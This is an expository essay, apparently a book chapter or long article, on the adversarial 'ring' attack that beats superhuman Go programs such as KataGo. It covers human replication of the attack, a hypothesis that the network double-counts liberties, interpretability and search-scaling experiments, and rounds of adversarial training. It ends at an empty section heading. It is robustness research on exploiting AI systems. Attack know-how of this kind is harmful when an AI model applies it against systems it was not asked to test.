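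Pelrine then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won each time. For comparison, Lantz writes in *Go Lives* that the top professional Shin Jinseo took two extra stones against KataGo, lost the first game and won the next two. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone.

The records also show how a human carries out the plan. In one game, Pelrine played White against KataGo, which ran at 100,000 visits with a newer network that was probably at least as strong as the 2022 one. The inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, Pelrine had arranged the stones so that filling the gap in the ring was Black's best move. KataGo therefore erred by failing to protect the ring later, not by building it. White had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

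A game against Leela Zero, also at 100,000 visits, went much the same way. At move 156, Leela Zero could still have saved its ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but it never did, and it resigned at move 199. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at a weaker setting of 4,096 visits. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had several holes, but the bot neither made its group safe nor captured key stones, though it could easily have done either.

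Throughout, Pelrine had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Players on the Online Go forum had the same problem when they tried to work out the attack from the published games. In the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player got a KataGo bot to give up a large group but still lost the game. Another reported a win against a KataGo bot at 50 playouts per move, which is below the superhuman range. A 5-kyu player in the same thread also reported a success, so the idea is within reach of ordinary club players, even if it takes an expert to use it reliably against a full-strength program.

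### Why a learnable strategy counts for more than a memorised game

Beating the program by replaying a game it once lost would show only that it plays badly in that one line, not what its mistakes there have in common with any others.

Nobody could beat KataGo 14 times out of 15 by memorising winning lines. If KataGo chose between two reasonable moves at each of its first 50 turns, the game could go about 10^15 ways. A person has to remember something much shorter, such as a plan to make a small group, let KataGo surround it, and then surround that ring without prompting it to defend. *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, contains a version of this argument. It reasons that people can't memorise a dense tree of winning lines, so whatever a computer teaches them has to be compressed into abstract ideas that apply to many positions.

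A short rule of this kind can work only if the program's mistakes share the feature that the rule describes. The rule also predicts that bots will misjudge the next ring, even if the bot is different, the surrounding stones are different, or the bot has nine extra stones. Pelrine tested several of these predictions, and they held.

The adversary's record is weaker evidence on this point, despite its thousands of games. A network can store far more about how one opponent plays than a person can, and if Wu is right, the adversary did. Its 97.3% win rate could therefore depend heavily on details of one KataGo network. Pelrine played few games, but those details can't explain his results.

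Some participants in the same discussion objected that a computer, not a human, had found the flaw, and that it had needed a good share of KataGo's own training budget. The post's author compared this to a chess player who prepares for an opponent with a computer and then wins at the board. The objection is relevant to who deserves credit for the win and to how hard such flaws are to find. It has little bearing on the flaw itself, because KataGo fails in the same way whoever discovered the plan.

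Pelrine's games don't show whether the ring itself causes KataGo's errors, because each game also has a very large group, enemy stones on both sides of it, and a capture that takes many moves. KataGo might misjudge such a group even if it didn't close on itself. Isolating the ring's effect requires pairs of nearly identical positions, one with the ring closed and one with it open.

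## How a network can miscount the liberties of a ring

David Wu suspects that KataGo's network counts some of a ring's liberties several times. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, he contrasts two ways of counting. One counts the set of empty points next to a group. The other passes running totals from stone to stone and adds them up. The two agree on nearly every group that comes up in normal play. But when a group forms a ring, the totals can keep travelling around it, and the second method then counts the same liberties again on each lap.

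### Two procedures

The set procedure follows the definition of a liberty. It starts at any stone of a chain and records the stones it has handled.

```
COUNT_BY_SET(start)
    to_visit  = {start}
    visited   = {}
    liberties = {}
    while to_visit is not empty:
        move one stone s from to_visit to visited
        add the empty points next to s to liberties
        add the friendly stones next to s to to_visit,
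            except those already in visited
    return the size of liberties
```

Each empty point appears in the set once, however many stones it touches. The procedure also handles each stone only once, so it always finishes, whatever the shape of the chain.

The summing procedure stores much less information. At each stone, it stores only which stone it just came from and how many more steps it may take.

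```
COUNT_BY_SUM(stone, previous, steps)
    total = number of empty points next to stone
    if steps > 0:
        for each friendly stone n next to stone, except previous:
            total = total + COUNT_BY_SUM(n, stone, steps - 1)
    return total
```

On a line or a tree (a shape whose branches never rejoin), this is enough to avoid visiting a stone twice, because the only way back to a stone is the way the procedure came. The procedure can still count a liberty twice if two stones of the chain touch it. For the bent chain on C3, D3 and D4, the code returns eight liberties instead of seven. Wu's version subtracts a penalty when the same group borders an empty point from several sides, which would correct the total to seven.

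Wu calls the set procedure mathematically more elegant and the summing procedure simpler to carry out. The summing procedure would become equivalent to the set procedure if it kept a record of every stone and empty point it had passed, but that takes extra memory. Programmers often make the same mistake when they write code to traverse a graph. They forget to record which points the code has visited, so it works on trees but fails on graphs with loops.

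A convolutional network seems well suited to the summing procedure, because information about a distant liberty has to travel along the group over many layers. Wu gives an example of a stone with one liberty of its own, to the north, that receives a count of three liberties from the east and one from the west. The network can then send 3 + 1 = 4 on to the west and 1 + 1 = 2 on to the east, and the stone's own total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. These numbers don't show which liberties were counted. If the stone is part of a ring, the liberty counted from the west may also be one of the three counted from the east, and the totals wouldn't reveal the overlap.

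The code above also fails on some very small loops, such as four stones in a square. That shape appears in nearly every game, so a network that used this method would need to correct for it. Wu expects such corrections to be easy to learn, because a few layers are enough to cover a small shape, the training games contain huge numbers of such shapes, and the network has to recognise a ring around a one-point eye anyway. The network has far fewer examples of large rings that are not already safe for some other reason, which Wu estimates occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. The hypothesis is therefore about large rings only, and whatever the network computes must be more complicated than a few lines of code.

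### Twenty-four stones with six liberties

This example illustrates the hypothesis and is not a measurement of KataGo. A chain of 24 stones forms the outline of a 7-by-7 square. It has six liberties, each touching exactly one of its stones, so COUNT_BY_SET returns six.

Now let COUNT_BY_SUM run from one of the stones for 40 steps. It adds up that stone's own liberties, those of the next 40 stones in one direction and those of the next 40 in the other. Call each of these numbers a stone-report. There are 81 of them, although the ring has only 24 stones. In general, a ring of n stones with L liberties gives an average total, after t steps in each direction, of

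$$\hat L = (2t+1)\,\frac{L}{n}.$$

Here that is 81 × 6/24 = 20.25, so the procedure counts about 20 liberties instead of six. The 81 reports make three full laps of 24, which contribute 18 liberties, plus nine more reports from the stones on the far side of the ring. If the liberties are evenly spaced, those nine add two or three, so every stone's total is 20 or 21.

Suppose the same 24 stones instead form a line, bent to fit on the board, and again have six liberties that each touch one stone. The procedure stops at the ends of the line and returns exactly six.

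Cutting the number of steps does not solve the problem:

| Steps in each direction | Reports at a stone on the ring | Average liberties counted on the ring | Reports at an end stone of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23 | 5.75 | 12 |
| 12 | 25 | 6.25 | 13 |
| 23 | 47 | 11.75 | 24 |
| 40 | 81 | 20.25 | 24 |

Eleven or twelve steps would give about the right count for this ring, but a stone at the end of the line would then have received liberty information from only about half the line. Receiving it from the whole line takes 23 steps, which nearly doubles the ring's count. Long lines are far more common than large rings, so training would favour more steps.

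An error of this size could easily lose a game. Suppose the ring has six liberties and is in a capturing race against a group with ten, with no eyes or shared liberties. The ring loses no matter who moves first. A player who counted 20 liberties for the ring would expect it to win comfortably and see no need to defend it. That would explain why a program plays elsewhere while one move could still save its ring, as KataGo did in the game Pelrine annotated.

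The example also shows how much the count could depend on one stone. If an enemy stone replaces a stone in the ring that touches none of the six liberties, the remaining 23 stones form an open chain that still has six liberties. COUNT_BY_SUM now correctly returns six, which is 14 or 15 fewer than it returned for the full ring.

The choice of 40 steps, one for each of the 2022 network's 40 blocks of layers, is arbitrary. In Wu's published design, an ordinary block contains two convolutions that each reach the neighbouring points, so information could travel up to twice as far. The network might also use only some of its layers to pass totals along, or shrink large totals. The hypothesis predicts that the network will overrate rings, but not by how much.

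### Breaking the ring

If Wu is right, breaking a ring should remove the error even if nothing else that matters in the fight changes. Wu tested this on positions that KataGo had misjudged in games with the adversary. He broke the ring with a crosscut, a square of four stones in which each player holds two opposite corners, so neither pair connects directly. The inner group still had no way out, but the stones around it no longer formed a connected loop. The misjudgement disappeared whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the inner group.

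Wu was answering a reader who doubted that miscounting could fully explain the failure, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu took this as support for the hypothesis, since the program handles inside liberties correctly when there is no large ring and fails consistently when there is one. Wu says the edits had consistent results across many positions, but the comment includes only one illustration and doesn't give the number of positions or how far the evaluations moved.

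Wang and colleagues documented similar tests more fully. They prepared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one with the ring broken or incomplete. They constructed one pair by hand on a simple board, took another from a game that one of them had played against KataGo, and adapted a third from a game between KataGo and the adversary. To get from one position to the other, they changed the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or moved one stone by one point.

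In the hand-made pair, breaking the ring didn't change the score, the fate or liberty count of any group, or the best next moves. In the pair from the human game, the score changed by at most one point, which didn't affect who was winning. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently.

These pairs are better evidence of what the network computes than Pelrine's games are, because both positions in a pair have the same group size, enemy stones on both sides of the group, and a long capture. An evaluation based on the true liberty counts and the true fate of each group would have stayed about the same, so the network must be responding to something else that changes when the ring opens.

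In ordinary games, a large closed loop of stones usually surrounds territory that its owner will keep, so a network could have learned that closed loops are safe without counting liberties. Like a network that double counts, it would change its evaluation when someone broke the loop. Varying the number of liberties would help to separate the two explanations. A network that double counts should rate a ring with one liberty much weaker than a ring with ten, because each lap adds only the liberties that are there, while a network that treats closed loops as safe should rate them about equally.

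Rings with gaps complicate both explanations. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo also misjudged a ring with one stone missing, and they suggest that the network probably still treats such a shape as a ring. This would make sense if totals pass along groups as well as solid chains, because stones on either side of a small gap are often connected in practice. But COUNT_BY_SUM as written would stop at the gap, and some of the edits that opened a ring did remove the error. A full account would have to explain which gaps have this effect.

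### Activations at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the 2022 network, which at each layer holds 256 numbers, called activations, for every point on the board. The grid formed by one of the 256 across the whole board is called a channel. The researchers ran the network without search on both positions of a pair and compared the activations layer by layer.

At layer 25 the two sets of activations were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels stood out, chiefly M4 and K15, which the researchers named after their places in a plot. In these channels the activations differed across the entire board, although the positions differed by as little as one stone. The same channels stood out in the hand-made pair and in the pair from the human game.

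Two further comparisons make it less likely that this was an accident. In the pair adapted from the adversary's game, the ring was safe, so the network was right to rate it highly. M4 and K15 still differed, but less strongly. As a control, the researchers took a position whose ring was already broken and changed a move unrelated to the ring. M4 and K15 showed no unusual difference there.

After the attack became known, KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training. Wang and colleagues then gave the same ring position to the 2022 network and to a later one that had trained on such positions. M4 and K15 again stood out at layer 26. The later training had changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

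Networks also change during ordinary training, so the team compared the 2022 network with four earlier versions and four later ones. Only the last two had trained on ring positions. Those two differed from the 2022 network much more than the others did, which suggests that the ring positions caused most of the change.

This comparison also gives a reason to doubt that the error starts at layer 26. Up to about layer 11, all nine networks responded similarly to the ring position. After that, the most recent network's responses gradually diverged from those of the others, clearly from around layer 16 and especially from layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the channels at layer 26 may not be the source of the error, even though it affects them most strongly. An error in an earlier layer could be spread over many channels and become noticeable only when a later layer concentrates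 it.

It is also unclear what M4 and K15 represent. They might carry an inflated liberty count, register the presence of a ring or, less interestingly, carry the network's evaluation of who is ahead. In the two pairs with a doomed ring, that evaluation changed dramatically, so a channel carrying it would change as well. In the control, the ring was safe, so the evaluation should be favourable whether the ring is closed or open, and the difference in such a channel should be fainter.

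Two details fit this reading. The differences covered the whole board, while a count of one group's liberties would most naturally appear on or near that group. The sign of the activations also depended on whose turn it was, as it would if they represented whether the player to move was winning. Neither detail is decisive, because the network could copy a liberty count to every point by global pooling, and its other channels may also switch sign with the turn.

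Comparisons like these can show where the network processes two positions differently, but not whether the difference causes the misjudgement, because a channel may change along with the evaluation without influencing it. To test for influence, a researcher could run the network on the ring position, replace the activations in M4 and K15 with those from the broken ring, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the evaluation then became correct, the network's error would have to pass through those channels. Wang and colleagues suggested targeting the channels with interventions of this kind but did not report any.

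Even a successful intervention would leave the counting hypothesis open, because it would show where the error occurs but not what quantity the network is computing. To identify the quantity, one could train a simple formula to estimate liberty counts from the activations for ordinary groups, then apply it to rings. If the network double counts, the formula should overestimate the liberties of rings. The excess should also grow from layer to layer and begin in a later layer for larger rings, because a total needs more layers to travel around them.

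### Liberties, eyes and other quantities

Wu's earlier account, in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, is less specific about what the network counts. It describes a procedure that moves along a group in every direction, adding up "eyes and/or liberties" until it reaches the ends. If it finds two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, it classifies the group as alive. A ring has no ends, so both counts go wrong. Wu called this description an oversimplification.

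KataGo's confidence of more than 99% in games it was losing fits an error about eyes somewhat better than an error about liberties. A group with two separate eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, so a network that counted one eye twice could rate the group as almost certainly alive. A high liberty count is weaker evidence of safety. If the surrounding groups all have two eyes, even a group with 20 liberties will eventually die unless it can make eyes of its own or escape.

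The network's inputs also suggest that it mistakes the ring for a group with two eyes, rather than one with many liberties. They include the exact liberty count once a ring is down to three. Yet KataGo's forecast often collapses only one move before the capture. A turn earlier, the ring would usually have had two or three liberties, and the input would have marked them. This would conflict with a belief that the ring had 20 liberties, but not with a belief that it had two eyes, because a group whose only two liberties are its two eyes is perfectly safe. This argument rests on the design of the inputs, and an inflated count built up in later layers might outweigh them.

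The network may not track literal liberties. Strong players care about how many moves it would take to capture a group, which can be more than its number of liberties. If a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first playing a connecting move, capturing the group takes three moves. This number can also depend on which enemy group is in the race, and a ko can make it uncertain. If the network estimates something like this, it could still add the same contribution twice on a ring, but a researcher looking for a literal liberty count inside the network might not find one.

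Global pooling raises another difficulty, because KataGo does not have to pass everything from neighbour to neighbour. Suppose the network marks each of the ring's six liberties with a 1 and every other point with a 0. The average over the board's 361 points is then 6/361, which gives the correct count. Getting the marks in place takes many local steps, but passing them round a ring doesn't inflate the count as passing totals would, because a point that receives the same mark twice is still just marked. The network could therefore carry out something close to the set procedure for a single group. With many groups this becomes awkward, since the average would mix their liberties together unless each group had its own channel. But the design doesn't force the network to miscount, so the explanation must also involve what training rewarded. Wu makes the same point, citing the rarity of large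 rings.

Some of KataGo's mistakes about large groups don't involve rings, including many that the adversary exploited before it settled on the ring attack. Pelrine's review of still earlier games suggested that KataGo's early networks, playing without search, had trouble judging liberties in a variety of positions. Double counting around a ring can't explain these errors. The network may have several faulty methods of judging whether a group is safe, of which the one for rings is the most useful to an attacker.

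Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo networks to resist one form of the attack after another, but new adversaries beat them by changing details such as the shape of the group inside the ring. Humans find these variations about equally easy to handle. The researchers concluded that what the networks had learned did not seem to carry over smoothly from one variation to the next. If a single faulty count caused every failure, correcting it should have helped with all of them. Training may instead have added separate corrections for particular kinds of ring and left the faulty count in place.

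Wu was more than 70% confident that the hypothesis is qualitatively right, meaning that convolution and the scarcity of rings are the main reasons for the failure, even if some details are wrong. In a later comment in the same discussion, Wu presented the summing procedure as a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation". Tseng and colleagues have since found the same weakness in a network built without KataGo's convolutions, which is evidence against convolution having such a large role.

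Confirming this directly would mean tracing the calculation through the network's layers. Haoxing Du had studied the policy network of Leela Zero, but wrote in the discussion where Wu set out the hypothesis that this work had not looked into the ring attack. Du said another group had examined a problem related to liberty counting but "didn't get very far", and still thought it would probably not be very hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. No published study since then appears to have traced how KataGo, or any other Go network, computes whether a ring is safe.

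## What more search repairs and what it leaves

KataGo's search could in principle correct any mistake its network makes about rings, if it follows a line as far as the capture. Some errors disappear with very little search. Wang and colleagues found that a script playing random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of games as White against the unpatched 2022 network without search, but did poorly once the network had 4 visits. The ring attack continues to work against much more search than that.

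### A million visits and ten million

The team ran the original adversary, at its usual 600 visits per move, against the unpatched 2022 network using far more visits than the 4,096 in the main experiments.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

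The drop from 97.3% is real, but with only 50 games at each of the higher settings, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance. Even at the low end of the last interval, the adversary wins more than half its games.

Ten million visits per move is 125 times as much search as ELF OpenGo used against professionals, and it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The game that Pelrine annotated lasted 298 moves, so KataGo would have needed more than six days to play its half with that much search.

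To finish the games in reasonable time, the team split KataGo's search into 10 parallel threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. Each thread starts on a line before the others' results are in, so a program tends to play worse with more threads at the same number of visits. With a single thread, KataGo might have lost somewhat less often at ten million visits.

Extra search helped KataGo much less against the adversary than it does in ordinary play. With about 2,400 times as much search, KataGo cut the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%. In Elo terms, the adversary's lead fell from about 620 points to about 160, a gain of some 460 points for KataGo. In ordinary play, the team estimates that an older KataGo network gains about 834 points from just 50 times as much search. The comparison is rough, because the 834 points are an extrapolation and the 72% comes from 50 games. But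 even if the adversary's true win rate were 58%, KataGo would have gained less than 600 points.

For Tseng and colleagues, one form of robustness is a program's ability to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by computing more during play. The 2022 network does badly by this standard, and the team found that later networks trained on ring positions could still lose at 65,536 visits.

### Why extra visits help slowly

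The reason lies partly in how the search divides its visits. In the standard AlphaZero rule, which KataGo uses with some changes, a search that has visited a position N times next follows the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Q(a) is the average value of the lines that began with a, P(a) is the probability, or prior, that the policy gives to a, N(a) is the number of visits to a, and c is a constant. The second term, the bonus for rarely tried moves, shrinks with each visit to the move and grows only with the square root of the total number of visits.

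Suppose that only one move saves KataGo's ring. The network considers the ring safe, so the move looks like a waste of a turn. Its prior is 0.001, and its apparent value is 0.02 below that of the favourite. With c = 1, the search keeps returning to the saving move until the bonus no longer covers the gap, which happens at about n visits, where

$$0.001\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n} = 0.02, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 0.05\sqrt{N} - 1.$$

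The saving move gets about 4 visits out of 10,000 and about 157 out of ten million (about 3 and 155 if we count the favourite's own small bonus). A thousand times as much search gives the move about forty times as many visits, so its share falls from 0.04% to 0.0016%. The search would need about 40 billion visits in total to give the move 10,000.

A few visits would be enough if they showed that the protective move was better. But each visit ends in an evaluation by the same network, which rates the ring as safe whether or not KataGo has just protected it. That evaluation stays wrong until the capture is near, so the search has to follow the attack almost to its end before the evaluations become useful.

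The attacking moves are hard to find for the same reason. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, filling its liberties looks pointless for the opponent too. Suppose the attack needs several such moves, each with the same prior and the same apparent disadvantage as before, and KataGo's replies in between are obvious. The search tries the first move of the attack after 400 visits. It tries the second when the position after the first move has itself had 400 visits, which takes 64 million visits in total. Reaching the third takes about 1.6 × 10^18. Real attacks are easier to find because some of the moves look natural for other reasons, but the example shows why a slightly longer trap can require vastly more search.

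Even after the search finds the capture, its choice of move can be slow to change, because Q is an average. Suppose the favourite has had a million visits with an average winning probability of 0.99, and every later visit returns 0. The search would need about 20,600 more visits to lower that average to 0.97, level with the saving move.

Theorists have studied extreme cases of this problem. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) analysed UCT, an earlier rule of the same family. UCT eventually settles on the best choice, but they constructed a tree in which the time UCT takes to first find the best outcome grows at least doubly exponentially with the tree's depth. In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected the proof and extended it to the AlphaZero rule.

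In their tree, the player chooses at each step whether to stop or go on. Stopping at once pays almost the maximum, stopping later pays less and less, and only going on D times in a row pays the full amount. Early samples therefore favour stopping immediately. If both choices always have a prior of one half, and k is half of c, the number of visits before the search first finds the best outcome is at least

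$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(kD)\rfloor}}.$$

For D = 20 and k = 2, this is 2^256, or about 10^77, although a tree with two choices at each of 20 steps has only about a million paths. (The paper gives over 10^200 for this case, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The tree is a deliberate worst case, not a Go position, and the bound would not apply to a search that never revisits finished lines. But it shows that a search can be certain to find the right move eventually and still fail with any feasible amount of computation.

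### Testing KataGo at the deciding move

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but this doesn't prove that more search helps KataGo evaluate rings better. The adversary models KataGo without search, so its model may become less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also form fewer rings. To rule out these explanations, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on fixed positions.

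They took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. From each game, their Go expert selected the last position in which KataGo could still have won, favouring positions where the right and wrong moves were clearly different. They checked which move KataGo ranked first with more search. An "inconclusive" move is typically a threat that the opponent has to answer, which only postpones the decision.

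| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The first row reflects how the games were selected, since KataGo had lost all of them at that setting. The other rows show a real improvement, and a patient user could wait for the longer searches.

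The improvement did not carry over to the final adversary, which had trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits. The team took five positions from games this adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits, again at KataGo's last chance to win, and gave KataGo a billion visits for each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. At the speed mentioned above, a billion visits would take over four days per move. The sample is small, and the positions are probably harder than average because they come from games KataGo had already lost with a million visits.

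The final adversary also sets longer traps. The team compared 25 of the earlier adversary's wins against light search with 25 of the final adversary's wins against ten million visits. The capture of the ring came an average of 6.36 moves after KataGo's last chance in the first set and 8.36 moves after it in the second (p = 0.014). The gap was only three moves in six games of the first set, but at least five in every game of the second. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in five of those six games. In the sixth, it failed at a million visits and succeeded at 2.5 million.

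Search corrects KataGo's judgement of rings, but an adversary trained against more search can learn to hide the capture further ahead. Because of the selection rule, KataGo needs much more search to see each additional move.

### The adversary's own search

The team also ran the reverse experiment, holding KataGo at 4,096 visits and varying the adversary's search, with about 150 games per setting. The adversary did best at 128 to 600 visits per move. Going beyond 600 didn't help and may have made it slightly worse.

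The result suggests that most of what the adversary needs is in its network, which has learned what kinds of position KataGo misjudges. If the adversary won by calculating further ahead than KataGo, more search should have helped it. Pelrine's success also fits this explanation, since no human can calculate more lines than KataGo.

But the adversary's search may have stopped helping for another reason. Since its model of KataGo is inaccurate, extra visits may go into answering moves that KataGo would not play. The 50 games at a million visits provide some evidence for this. The adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had a guaranteed win at some point but then let the ring escape.

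The researchers went back to the last winning position in each of the five games and switched the adversary to its recursive search, which also simulates KataGo's search. The adversary's own search still used only 600 visits. With 10 simulated visits for each of KataGo's replies, it found the right move in two of the five positions. With 100 it found three, with 10,000 four, and with 100,000 all five. Simulating 100 visits would add about 60,000 visits per move, far fewer than the million KataGo was using.

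If the adversary had won all five games, its win rate at a million visits would have been 92% instead of 82%. This is an upper estimate, because finding one right move doesn't guarantee a win, but it means that some of KataGo's apparent improvement with search came from the adversary's bad predictions. A weaker version of the adversary also played full games against KataGo at 8,192 visits, with 48 games per setting. Its win rate also tended to rise, though unevenly, as it simulated more search.

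### Search that proves its answer

KataGo's search averages estimates, so it can be very confident and wrong. A solver, another kind of program, gives an answer only when it has a proof. To prove that a group can live, it builds a solution tree, which contains one move at each of the defender's turns and every legal move at each of the attacker's. Every branch must end in a position where an exact test shows that the group is pass-alive. The solver can use a neural network to choose which moves to try first, but a bad choice slows the solver without making its answer wrong.

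Examining every legal move separately would be hopeless on a full-size board. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021), by Chung-Chin Shih and colleagues in Taiwan, describes a solver that avoids this by working out a relevance zone, a set of points such that nothing outside it can change the result. In one example, on a 7-by-7 board, Black attacks at D1, and White replies at E2 and has two eyes. The zone that White's safety depends on doesn't include D1, so the same reply works against any other Black move outside the zone. Black has only two legal moves inside it, E2 and F2, and White has a winning answer to both, which completes the proof.

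The group tested its solver on 106 full-board problems from grandmaster Cho Chikun's dictionary of life and death, allowing five minutes for each. An ordinary tree search using ELF OpenGo's network proved none of them. The same network with relevance zones proved 36, and a network trained to make groups live in as few moves as possible proved 68. *A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (Shih, Wei and colleagues, 2022) raised the total to 83 by having the solver store local patterns it had already proved and reuse them elsewhere.

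Shih, Wu and colleagues examined seven of the 83 solutions in detail in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). Some of the network's errors resemble KataGo's errors about rings. In one problem, Black can live only by letting White capture some stones and then capturing White's stones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the network gave one position in the solution a value of 0.99 for White, although Black was winning. In a similar problem, it gave 0.99 to Black where White was winning, and the search eventually lowered this to −0.95. The researchers suspect such patterns were too rare in the network's training data.

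Search could correct that second error partly because the network's policy was better than its value estimate. The policy gave the right first move a prior of 0.11, the second highest on the board. Under the selection rule above, with the same gap in value, a move with that prior would get hundreds of visits out of 10,000, compared with 4 for the move that saves the ring. The solver also had an exact test for life at the end of each line, so it didn't have to rely on the network there.

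The solver did not solve the other 23 problems in five minutes, the time it typically took to examine about 200,000 positions. It gives no answer to those problems, whereas KataGo would still give an estimate. Even when the solver finds a proof, it settles only the question that the researchers set. In one problem, it found a way to live that the dictionary rejects for securing less territory, so it could be the wrong choice in a real game.

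These solvers are far from protecting KataGo against the ring attack. The test problems exclude ko and seki, and a ko can decide whether a ring survives. Size is another obstacle. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a 7-by-7 variant of Go in which White wins by making any group live. The best solver for that game had solved only 16 selected openings, each three moves long. In 10,000 positions sampled from four of those openings, the average relevance zone covered 26.5 of the board's 49 points, and the paper's new method reduced this to 22.8. On a full board, a fight over a ring involves the ring, the group inside it and the stones around it, so its relevance zone could easily be larger than the whole 7-by-7 board.

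## Training on the losing positions

Extra search can work around the network's mistake about rings without removing it. Training can change the network itself, and KataGo's developers began to try this in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues published an early version of their attack.

Such training also tests what a network can learn from its losses. A person who has lost one ring learns that rings can run out of liberties, and will watch the next one even if it is larger or elsewhere on the board. A network trained on lost rings might learn the same general lesson, or it might learn to handle only rings like those it trained on. It would beat the old adversary either way, so researchers train a new adversary against the improved network to find out which it learned. If it learned the general lesson, the new adversary should have to find a way to win other than capturing rings that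 the network could easily have saved.

### KataGo's own defence

KataGo already used this method. It starts about 14% of its self-play games from chosen positions that rarely come up otherwise, such as those from the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. In mid-December 2022 the developers added hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. Wang and colleagues report that 0.08% of games started from these positions at first. KataGo played both sides of these games to the end and learned from them as from any others.

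Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason come up in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. The added games, though only one in 1,250, may therefore have at least doubled the number of such rings the network trained on. As players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, the developers added those too, and their share of training games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

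This was enough to stop the original adversary. It won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits, and about 6% of games when the network didn't search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks that had practised on rings. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The counts are on FAR AI's page *Early adversarial training*.

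Tseng and colleagues went on to attack KataGo's later networks. They estimate that the December 2023 network had 3.3 times as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network. They trained the retrained adversary further, repeatedly switching it to KataGo's newest network, so they called it the continuous adversary. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the continuous adversary's games to the training data, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The team then trained the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. This produced the big adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring.

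| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no training on rings | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

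The 17.5% comes from only 40 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. Even so, the defended networks clearly did better than the 2022 network, which lost 82% of its games with a million visits. They were still easy to beat by ordinary standards. An opponent that wins 56% of its games against a program at 65,536 visits would normally have to be among the strongest Go players in the world.

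FAR AI's page *Positional adversarial training* describes one of the big adversary's wins at that setting. The adversary had begun its wide inner group by move 23 and filled it out by move 63. Around move 129 it started to surround KataGo's stones in earnest, connecting its own stones along the way to give the surrounding groups plenty of liberties. KataGo could have saved its ring by capturing one of those groups, but the more liberties they had, the further ahead it needed to look. KataGo closed the ring at move 198, which in this game was also the losing move, and the adversary captured the ring at move 233.

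Tseng and colleagues also report in their introduction that further training raised the original adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power used to train the defence. They don't name the network or the number of visits there, but the 8% figure suggests the May 2024 network. The big adversary took 3,671 GPU-days, including training for the earlier adversaries it was built from, which is 8.8% of the 41,511 used for that network. The continuous adversary took 13%. The visit count was probably around 512, since the big adversary had to win 90% of its training games at that setting before it moved on to 1,024. If so, the 92% and the 56% in the table are win rates for the same two players at different amounts of search.

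It is less clear that the defence made each new attack take more computation. Wang and colleagues thought it had, since each percentage point of win rate against the May 2023 network took more computation than against networks with no training on rings. They suggested that with much more of this training, KataGo might take too much computation to exploit. But the next two adversaries show no such increase. Both started from the same retrained adversary. The continuous adversary needed another 1,098 GPU-days, and the big adversary needed only 293, although its target had practised more on rings. The big adversary also won more games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, 35% to the continuous adversary's 27%. Tseng and colleagues attributed the difference to a slow training schedule and to the continuous adversary having settled by chance on a narrow kind of ring that was hard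 to improve. The team stopped training the big adversary while it was still improving.

The May 2024 network is the newest one the team attacked. That same month, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks of a larger design, which the team left out because its modified version of KataGo couldn't run them without more engineering work. The win rates in the table therefore may not hold for the networks of 2025 and 2026.

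### Nine rounds of attack and defence

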